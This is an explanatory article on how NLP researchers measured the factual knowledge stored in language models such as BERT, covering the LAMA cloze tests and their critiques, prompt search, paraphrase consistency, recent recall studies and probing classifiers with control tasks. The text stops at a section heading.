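# What language models know: how NLP researchers tested for it, and how their question differs from ARC's "latent knowledge"

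## Testing stored facts by filling in a blank

A language model is a computer program that takes the words so far in a text, or the words on either side of a gap, and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the next or missing word. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters (millions or billions of numbers) until it gives high probability to the words that occur there. Much of that text states facts, and some of those facts may end up stored in the parameters. Since 2019, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have tried to measure how many facts are stored this way and to work out in what sense a model can be said to know them. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, posed a related problem called "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people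 cannot check the answer.

The early NLP experiments centred on BERT, a model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a training task much like a school gap-fill test. The software picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and has BERT predict the originals from the context on both sides. At each masked position, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers), which a final layer converts into a probability for each of about 30,000 tokens. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT-large, the larger of the two versions, has 340 million parameters, very few by present standards.

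A knowledge base, the older way to store facts in a computer, holds them as fact triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A user queries it by leaving one place open, as in (Dante, born-in, X). To fill a knowledge base from ordinary text, engineers chain together programs that find names, decide which person or place each name refers to, and extract the relation between them, so errors in one program affect the next. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed skipping these steps and querying a language model with a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank such as "Dante was born in ___".

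Cloze prompts test for knowledge through the model's output. The other way is to examine the model's internal states, the vectors it computes between input and output, usually by training a small classifier to predict some property from them. The literature uses "probe" for both. Petroni and colleagues call their set of cloze prompts a probe although it involves no training, and the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) lists cloze, question and classification datasets together under "factual knowledge probing". Using "probe" only for the trained classifier and calling the set of cloze prompts a test avoids confusion.

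### The LAMA test

The test is LAMA, short for "LAnguage Model Analysis". Petroni and colleagues drew its facts from four collections:

- Google-RE, facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia. LAMA uses three relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death.
- T-REx, a set of triples from Wikidata, the public knowledge base linked to Wikipedia. LAMA uses 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each.
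- ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense relations such as "ravens can fly".
- SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, from which the researchers took 305 questions that make sense without an accompanying passage.

The researchers then turned each fact into a cloze prompt. For each Google-RE and T-REx relation, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and masked the object. For ConceptNet, they used an existing sentence containing both the subject and the object. They reworded the SQuAD questions one by one, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

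They kept only facts whose object is a single token, because generating longer answers requires extra settings that would make the models' knowledge harder to measure. They had all six models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, those shared by all the models' vocabularies, because a longer list makes it harder to rank the right word first. A model scored 1 on a fact if it ranked the right word first and 0 otherwise. When a question had several right answers (a country may border many others), they removed all the right answers except the one being tested from the list before ranking. They averaged the scores within each relation and then across relations.

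They define knowledge in terms of this procedure, so a model knows a fact "if it can successfully predict masked objects in cloze sentences" that express it. They treat the score as a lower bound, since the model might have given the correct answer to a different wording. The definition doesn't specify how the model arrives at the word, and most later criticism starts from this omission.

The researchers compared the models' scores with three baselines. The first always gives the most common object for the relation, counted on the test data itself, so its score is the best a model could get while ignoring the subject. The second is a relation-extraction system, a trained program that builds triples from text. The researchers gave it the sentences that state the tested facts. A stronger version also had an "oracle" for linking names to entities, which let it get credit for a triple of the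 right type even when it had picked the wrong subject. The third, used for SQuAD, is DrQA, a system trained to retrieve Wikipedia articles and pick answers out of them. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the right word ranked first.

| Source of facts | BERT-large | Relation extraction with oracle | Commonest object | DrQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 | – |
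| T-REx, all relations | 32.3 | 33.8 | 22.0 | – |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 74.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 | – |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 34.2 | 33.8 | 23.9 | – |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 24.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | – |
| ConceptNet | 19.2 | – | 4.8 | – |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | – | – | 37.5 |

BERT-large came close to the extraction system on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE, although it had no sentences to consult at test time. On SQuAD it fell far behind DrQA when only the first answer counted. The gap was smaller when a right answer anywhere in the top ten counted, with BERT-large at 57.1% and DrQA at 63.5%. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever larger collections of text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted in the usual way.

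On T-REx, always guessing a relation's most common object, whatever the subject, scores 22.0%. BERT-large beats this by about ten points overall, but by barely two on many-to-many relations. Its score is impressive on one-to-one relations such as capitals, where giving the same answer every time is useless, though only two of the 41 relations are of that type. Its lowest score is 1.4%, on birth dates.

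The LAMA researchers recognized part of the difficulty. BERT-large does better, but they write that this "does not mean it does so for the right reasons". Google-RE's source sentences were probably in BERT's training text, but BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. One of their measurements supports this possibility. BERT-large did better when the object appeared often in the training text, but the frequency of the subject made no such difference.

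### Answers that a good guesser would get right

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) explains the worry with a quiz. Someone who claims to know many facts is asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais and correctly answers "French". Asked the same about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, they answer "Italian". They got half the questions right, but the second answer raises doubt about whether they knew the first or guessed it from the name. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, gave these same two answers.

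LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is a version of LAMA without the facts that a name gives away. It shows how much of the LAMA score came from names. Two filters produce it. The first removes every fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This took out 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second removes facts about people that BERT can guess from their names. For Jean Marais, BERT completes "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers to either, the filter deletes the fact about his language.

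On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after both. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Scores on some relations fell much more than the average. BERT-large dropped from 78.2% to 58.6% on native language and from 45.1% to 4.4% on "named after".

Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-large in which a vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, replaces the spelled-out name. It scored 28.5% on the full set and 27.8% on LAMA-UHN, so the questions left after filtering cannot be much harder in general. However, the filter can remove questions about facts that BERT had stored. It drops the Jean Marais question whether or not BERT had stored the fact, because a right answer there is poor evidence either way. The 23.0% is therefore BERT's score on questions where two known shortcuts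 don't work, and the 7.6-point drop does not measure the share of LAMA that BERT had guessed.

A model can make good guesses from the relation as well as from names, since many of the people in LAMA were born in the same few cities. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx but in which each possible answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in LAMA, but under 8% in WIKI-UNI.

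BERT-large's predictions were distributed similarly on the two datasets. Its five most frequent answers per relation accounted for 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, but its precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues then masked the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's predictions for the second blank with its predictions for the full WIKI-UNI prompts. The two distributions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They call this "guided guessing", in which the template fixes a distribution of likely answers and the subject shifts it slightly.

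They conclude that models like BERT cannot serve as reliable knowledge bases, and that seems right for a user who wants correct answers. On the narrower question of whether BERT holds any facts, their results are more favorable than that conclusion suggests. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, where answers are evenly spread. BERT-large beats that strategy by about eight points on LAMA and about fifteen on WIKI-UNI, so it must be using the subject to some extent. Part of its lead may still come from guessing based on names, because WIKI-UNI does not remove names that hint at the answer. The fall in precision from LAMA to WIKI-UNI also has a second possible cause, which is that an even spread brings in more rare answers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) notes that recall of facts rises with how often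 an entity appears in the training text, and that rare entities are still difficult for very large models.

BERT may mainly be good at recognising what kind of word belongs in the blank. The researchers who built LAMA had already observed that BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as the wrong city when the answer was a city. When Cao and colleagues put ten worked examples before each prompt, precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from BERT identifying the right type of answer more often. Among candidates of the same type, the right answer rose in BERT's ranking in 33% of cases, fell in 31%, and kept its place in the rest.

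*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) takes this further with fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. When the candidate answers are limited to words of the right type, choosing the one whose vector is closest to the subject's scores higher than BERT on LAMA. Nobody would say that a table of word similarities knows where Dante was born. However, limiting the candidates spares fastText from having to work out the right type of answer, which BERT does well, and the paper acknowledges that BERT may still be better at the whole task.

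None of these experiments shows directly that word co-occurrence in the training text causes the answers. Retraining the model on altered text would test this cleanly, but it would be very expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the effect from existing models. They counted how often each subject and object appear in the same sentence in Wikipedia and the book corpus. They then compared cases that differed only in whether the object was the one that appeared most often with the subject or the one that appeared second most often. To detect whether a model ignores the relation, they also included prompts about a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___" alongside "Safari is a product of ___".

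BERT-large's chance of predicting an object rose by 19.8 percentage points if that object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. It rose by 9.3 points if the object was the one that appeared most often with the template, and by 4.1 points if the exact sentence appeared in the training text. So co-occurrence matters much more than word-for-word memory, at least on a strict definition of a word-for-word match. These causal estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions, an assumption the researchers say they cannot test.

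Elazar and colleagues also argue that if a model has never read where Enrico Fermi was born, it can sensibly guess Rome from his Italian name, and the guess takes nothing away from the facts it has read. They argue that this defence does not apply to LAMA, because LAMA's facts come from a knowledge base built on Wikipedia, which was in the training text.

### Adding "not", and adding a distraction

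If BERT had learned that birds can fly, it should complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" differently. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into about 43,000 LAMA prompts and compared the answers with those for the original prompts. BERT-large completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a higher probability than it had after "Birds can ___". On many-to-one T-REx relations, its top answer was the same with and without the negation in 45% of cases, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

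They also compared the full ranking of candidate words before and after negation. For BERT-large, the rank correlation was above 0.84 on most parts of LAMA. A reviewer asked whether the rankings would stay this similar after any change to the sentence, so the researchers compared pairs such as "Einstein born in ___" and "Newton born in ___". The correlation between these was significantly lower on most parts of LAMA. Changing the subject thus affected the predictions more than negating the sentence did, which is consistent with a model that mostly matches subjects with the words that usually appear with them.

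Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn from, so they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many "x is not good" sentences as "x is good" ones. It memorised the sentences it had seen (accuracy 0.9) but did badly on new ones (0.2). After further training on sentences labelled true or false, the same model classified new sentences perfectly. So the architecture can handle negation, but gap-filling alone did not teach the model to do so.

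The negated test is better at exposing a failure than at confirming that a model understands negation. Completing "Birds cannot" with *fly* is plainly wrong, but a model can avoid repeating its answer to "Birds can" without understanding anything. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) observes that a model can achieve a low error rate on this test just by behaving randomly when it meets a negation. The failure is also more typical of older models. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) cites a finding that ChatGPT already handled negation much better than its predecessors.

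Kassner and Schütze based their second experiment on priming, a psychological effect in which an earlier word influences a person's response to a later one. They took the questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong word in front. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, BERT-large answered "talk". A randomly chosen word made BERT-large lose 22% of its correct answers on many-to-one T-REx relations. A word that had ranked high among its own wrong answers made it lose 60% on those relations and 99.5% on birthplaces in Google-RE. Putting twenty filler sentences ("Good to know.") between that word and the prompt reduced the T-REx loss to 41% but barely changed the birthplace loss.

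*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), by the team behind LAMA, qualifies this. The researchers added to each prompt a misleading Wikipedia passage about another subject with a different answer to the same question. BERT-large lost 12.4 points when they joined the passage and prompt into one stretch of text, but only 0.5 when they marked the passage as a separate segment. They explain that BERT also learns in training to judge whether one segment follows another, and may give less weight to text that doesn't follow. BERT classed roughly 90% of the passages that a search system had retrieved for the question as belonging with the prompt, but no more than 14% of the misleading ones.

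BERT's weakness therefore comes partly from how the input is laid out. This is still awkward for LAMA's definition of knowing, because a person who knows where someone was born would still know it if a separator were missing.

### Telling recall from guesswork

Part of the trouble, as Kassner and Schütze point out, is that a model under LAMA cannot decline to answer. It must rank some word first, so a correct blind guess scores the same as a remembered fact. The model's probabilities help a little, since the LAMA paper reports that BERT-large was right more often when its top answer had a high probability. But Kassner and Schütze found no probability threshold that separated valid answers to the ordinary prompts from invalid answers to the negated ones.

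Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to sort a model's answers by how it produced them. Their method, PRISM, builds separate sets of prompts for a given model, covering exact recall of a fact, heuristics, guesswork, and ordinary text completion. They then examined which parts of the network mattered for each set. For exact recall, these were feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, as earlier work on stored facts had reported. For guesswork and heuristics, late feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. If this holds across models, a model can produce the same correct word through different computations, and a score that counts only correct words does not distinguish between them.

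Newer tests have dropped the single-token blank. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The model answers in free text, without documents or tools, and a second language model grades the answer as complete recall, partial recall or failure. The model no longer chooses from a fixed list of 21,000 candidates, which made guessing a good deal easier in LAMA. Declining to answer still counts as a failure, just like a wrong answer, because the response contains no correct account.

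## How the wording of the question changes the estimate

A model that gets "Dante was born in ___" wrong might still get "Dante's birthplace was ___" right. When Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, they found that for some relations, other templates worked better or worse than the one they had chosen. They therefore treated the LAMA score as a lower bound on what the model knows. They compare the model to a knowledge base that files employment under "works-for". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, although the fact is there.

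The lower-bound argument rests on two assumptions. The first, that a wrong answer doesn't prove the fact is missing, is hard to dispute. The second is that a right answer proves the fact is present, and the experiments on guessable names had already cast doubt on it. If a model guesses ten answers correctly and misses five facts it has stored, its score is five too high, so it isn't a lower bound. The second assumption matters more when researchers choose prompts based on the scores they produce.

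### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the lower bound by finding better prompts automatically. To get some of these, they took correct subject-object pairs for each relation, found Wikipedia sentences containing both, and kept the words in between. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", where only "is" stands between the two names. For such sentences they used a parser, a program that works out which words depend grammatically on which. They followed the shortest chain of dependencies from subject to object and kept the stretch of sentence it spans, which here gives "capital of x is y".

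The researchers made other prompts by paraphrasing. A translation system turned a prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, and they kept the English versions with the highest probability over the round trip. "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y".

Each method supplied up to 40 prompts per relation. To choose among them, the researchers collected about 950 further facts per relation from Wikidata, none of them in LAMA, and measured how often each prompt drew the right answer. They could then use the best prompt alone or combine several. The simpler way of combining takes the K best prompts and gives each candidate answer y, for subject x and relation r, the average of its log probabilities:

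s(y | x, r) = (1/K) Σᵢ log P(y | x, tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the i-th prompt and P is the probability the model gives to y in the blank. The method picks the answer with the highest average. A more elaborate version replaces 1/K with a separate weight for each prompt and tunes the weights on the Wikidata facts.

Jiang and colleagues use DirectX, a Microsoft product, to illustrate the effect of wording. Log probabilities are negative, so a value closer to zero means a more likely word.

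| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ___" (hand-written) | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| "___ released the DirectX" (mined) | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| "DirectX is created by ___" (paraphrased) | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Average | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

With the hand-written prompt alone, BERT answers Intel. With the mined prompt, Intel is not among the top five words, and the fifth scores −3.19. Intel's average log probability across the prompts must therefore be below −2.18, which puts Microsoft ahead. Averaging the plain probabilities would have kept Intel ahead, because the hand-written prompt makes it much likelier than any other word. Jiang and colleagues found that averaging the logarithms, which penalises a word that any one prompt makes very unlikely, worked better.

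The next table gives accuracy on LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations, in percent.

| Prompts for each relation | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Any one prompt may succeed | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Small changes in wording can have a large effect. Replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" gained 23.2 points on that relation, and replacing the awkward "x is a subclass of y" with the more common "x is a type of y" gained 22.7 points. A single prompt can also understate the difference between models. ERNIE, a model similar to BERT with added information about entities, beat BERT-base by 1.0 point on the hand-written prompts and by 4.2 points on the best combination of prompts.

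BERT-large improved almost as much on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name. Its score there rose from 24.2% to 34.5%, so the new prompts were not simply better at exploiting names. On Google-RE, however, its score rose only from 10.5% to 11.3%. For birth dates, one of the three relations in Google-RE, only one prompt ever produced a correct answer.

The last row of the table is a poor estimate of stored facts because the model gets dozens of attempts at each question, and each extra attempt is another chance to produce the right word by luck. Jiang and colleagues use that row as an upper bound on what any way of combining these prompts could achieve.

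### Do better prompts find facts or teach them?

The search for prompts uses pairs with known answers. These exclude the tested pairs, but their answers follow a similar distribution. For example, more than half of the people in LAMA's native-language relation speak French, so a prompt that nudges BERT towards "French" will score better even if BERT retrieves no facts about those people.

Jiang and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, which computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averages the results. Suppose 60 out of 100 people speak French and the other 40 are split among eight other languages. Always answering "French" scores 60% on the ordinary measure. It scores 11% on the stricter one, which is the average of 100% for French and zero for each of the other eight languages. Across LAMA, the score for always giving the most common answer falls from 22.0% to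 2.2%.

On the stricter measure, the weighted combination raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6% and BERT-large from 25.7% to 30.7%. Both gains are less than half the gains in ordinary accuracy. The best single prompts for BERT-base, which had added three points of ordinary accuracy, added nothing here. The smaller gains were partly to be expected, since the researchers had tuned the weights for ordinary accuracy, but they also suggest that the new prompts helped mostly with answers that were already common.

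Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* tested this suspicion. Other researchers had already gone further than Jiang and colleagues in optimising prompts. Their 2020 method, AutoPrompt, builds a prompt token by token, each time picking the one that most raises the probability of the right answers. The resulting prompts need not be English. For citizenship, it produced "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". Zhong and colleagues proposed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words around the subject with a few adjustable vectors. It tunes these vectors on 800 known facts per relation and leaves the model unchanged. BERT-base scored 48.6% on LAMA with OptiPrompt, compared with 42.2% with AutoPrompt.

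They then tested how many answers could be predicted from known facts alone, without a language model. A simple classifier that learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers got 24.6% of LAMA right, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help with John Donne's birthplace. The classifier had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. It got 62.0% of the questions about manufacturers right.

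To test whether prompts can pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random parameters. This network had not been trained on any text, so any right answers had to come from the facts used to tune the prompt. AutoPrompt got nothing right in this setting, but OptiPrompt got some answers right, mostly by finding a prompt that always produced the most common answer. When the researchers randomised only the vectors for the input words, both methods got some answers right. AutoPrompt also found a prompt of this kind for the real BERT, which made it answer "bishop" for every subject of the relation "position held". Researchers had already used similar controls for probing classifiers, where there is the same doubt about where right answers come from.

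Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the simple classifier, or either of two randomised BERTs trained on the known facts, could predict it, and hard otherwise. LPAQA is the archive of prompts that Jiang and colleagues released, and the table uses its best single prompts for BERT-base. The figures are percentages of facts that BERT-base got right.

| Facts | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
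|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

The LPAQA prompts gained 5.5 points on easy facts and 1.3 on hard ones. AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts is almost entirely on easy facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which is the study's best evidence that a better prompt can bring out facts that BERT had stored but the hand-written prompts had missed. It isn't proof because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, some hard facts may be predictable from the known ones in ways that their three models didn't find. The split can also undercount what BERT had stored, since BERT may well have stored some of the easy facts.

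A score from optimised prompts therefore mixes facts the model had stored with information the search added, and it can't serve as a lower bound on the model's knowledge until someone separates the two. Hand-written prompts avoid most of this problem because nobody tunes them on hundreds of answers, but they miss some facts the model has stored.

### Agreement between wordings

Researchers can also check whether a model gives the same answer to every wording of a question, instead of looking for the best wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel for this purpose, a set of 328 prompts for 38 relations, with about nine wordings for each. They started from the LAMA templates, added the LPAQA prompts that were correct paraphrases, and found or wrote the rest. Graduate students who were shown a sample agreed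 in 95.5% of cases that the sentences were paraphrases. The researchers also made the task easier for the models by restricting the candidate answers to those that occur in the relation.

BERT-large gave the same answer, right or wrong, to two wordings of the same question 61.1% of the time. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with Madagascar and "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg.

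BERT-large got 48.1% of these facts right with the original LAMA wording. The figure is 65.7% if a fact counts when at least one wording gets the right answer, and 29.5% if every wording must. The estimate of how much the model knows therefore more than doubles if knowing a fact means answering correctly at least once rather than every time. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.1%, not far below the strict figure, and would be perfectly consistent because the answer doesn't depend on the question. Agreement between wordings is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the answers are also right.

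There is some evidence that models answer more consistently about facts they have stored. BERT-large's answers to different wordings agreed 65.2% of the time when at least one wording drew the right answer, and 48.1% of the time when none did. Training can also reduce the inconsistency. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further, on three relations, to give matching predictions for paraphrases. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

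*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) introduced *MyriadLAMA*, a larger set of varied prompts, and also showed that models hold more facts than even the best single template for each relation brings out.

### Recall and wording in current models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four test sets and gave them to 13 more recent models, which answered in free text. They used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with the results in 92–98% of the cases they checked. They also switched off random sampling so that any change in the answer would come from the rewording.

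Rewording the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, barely changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy, but it changed which questions the model answered correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. It answered 49.2% correctly in at least one wording, but only 25.0% in every wording. The researchers also compared its result on each original question with its most frequent result across the wordings. The most frequent result was not correct for 11.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and was correct for 7.2% of the rest. Each group is about 4% of all the questions, so the changes nearly cancel out in the average.

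Faghih and colleagues treat the at-least-one figure as an approximate ceiling on what the model knows. Lucky guesses are rarer in free text than in LAMA, but several attempts still give the model more chances to guess right. They tried to exploit the gap by having models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it, with mixed results. Six out of seven models got more answers right, with GPT-4.1 going from 39.4% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers also rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, largely because it more often guessed instead of declining to answer.

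*RoParQ* (2025), a test built from paraphrased questions, found that models with more parameters usually answer more consistently, though gaps remain. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers trained a model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but make another model answer wrongly. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single rewording, but they still failed on some of the worst ones. Because the rewordings came from a search for failures, they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

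In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) require only one success to say that a model has stored a fact, which they call encoding, but consistent success to say that it knows the fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then either have it continue the text or ask it a direct question. Success on either test is enough. To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer four questions without the article, two wordings that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject. It answers each question eight times and must be right in more than half of the gradable answers.

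By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer straight away. Most of the strongest models' errors on these questions therefore involved facts that the model could reproduce in the right context. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters lacked 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion lacked 23%.

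Calderon and colleagues found that wording in the narrow sense made no significant difference in 104 statistical tests comparing phrasings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones. This is compatible with the flips that Faghih and colleagues observed, because the tests compared whole distributions of scores, where gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. The eight attempts per question may matter too. A model that is almost equally likely to give either of two answers can switch between them after a trivial change to the question, and with only one answer per wording, the switch looks like sensitivity to the wording itself.

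The direction of the question mattered more. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice versions, models did no worse with reverse questions, so they could recognise answers they hadn't been able to produce. Rarity also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

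The strongest models failed to recall a smaller share of facts, 11–12%, when they could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which is usually called thinking. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, now have successors.

The figure of 95–98% depends on a generous test of storage. The passage before the answer averages 116 words, which gives a model far more to guess from than "Dante was born in ___" does. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues selected facts whose answers should be hard to guess from the passage, and they didn't allow thinking during the storage test. When models designed for thinking were allowed to use it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored by this test but failed to recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. This difference is partial evidence that the test measures more than good guessing from the passage,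 because the models recovered these facts without the passage.

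## Reading a model's internal states, and what a reading proves

A model's answers reveal only the knowledge that reaches its output. To look for more, researchers train a probing classifier on the model's internal states. In the early work it usually predicted a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the language model, so that nothing in the experiment changes its parameters.
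2. Run sentences through it and save the vector it computes for each word at one layer, or stage, of the network.
3. Train the classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, using sentences that people have labelled.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled sentences it has not seen.

High accuracy suggests that the model encodes parts of speech, but the classifier also learns from the labels in step 3. It could learn that "dog" is a noun and "of" is a preposition, and would then need the vector only to identify the word. The same doubt applies to optimised prompts.

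### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a classifier can learn by itself. Their control task keeps the sentences and the 45 part-of-speech labels but assigns each distinct word a label at random. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Grammar and context don't help predict these labels, so the classifier has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

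They trained two types of classifier on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. The linear classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The other type, a small neural network with one hidden layer, can combine those numbers in more complicated ways. The figures are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
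|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gains a tenth of a point on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned much of the task itself. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such classifiers, switches off random parts of the network during training, but it left selectivity at 4.1.

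The larger network also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of plurals and of proper nouns separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Earlier studies had found higher part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first represents parts of speech better. With a linear classifier, accuracy falls from 97.2% on the first layer to 96.6% on the second, but selectivity rises from 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer's accuracy may be higher because that layer is closer to the input, which makes words easier to identify, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. The second layer is also much more selective than an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors, which had a selectivity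 of only 20.6. The untrained network's accuracy was 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

The pattern is less consistent on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer was more selective with every classifier, but in their table the bilinear classifier, the counterpart of the linear one, has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

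Success on a control task also depends on the model, whose states must identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt and scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. It would rank as the worst method in the study by selectivity, but another of the study's tests ranked it best. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the classifier alone.

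Control tasks work best for properties of single words. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A classifier can memorise labels for words because words recur, but most sentences occur only once. Later researchers have adapted the idea by asking what else a classifier could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict which states from a chain of reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a classifier could score well by working out a state's position. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 classifiers in the main analysis outperformed that control.

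### Baselines, data and the choice of property

Even when a classifier is selective, an accuracy such as 87.8%, Belinkov's example, means little without a comparison. For a baseline, researchers can use the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or that of a classifier trained on the states of a randomised network. Such classifiers often do surprisingly well. For an upper limit, researchers can use human performance or a model trained specifically for the task.

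The result also depends on the data used to train the language model and the data used to train the classifier. If two models learned from different texts, their scores may differ because of the texts and not the models' designs. Belinkov found few studies that varied either dataset on its own.

A probing classifier can also detect only a property that someone chose in advance, usually one with labelled data. Contrast-consistent search, a later method, needs no labels but still looks for a chosen property, truth.

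### How powerful should the classifier be?

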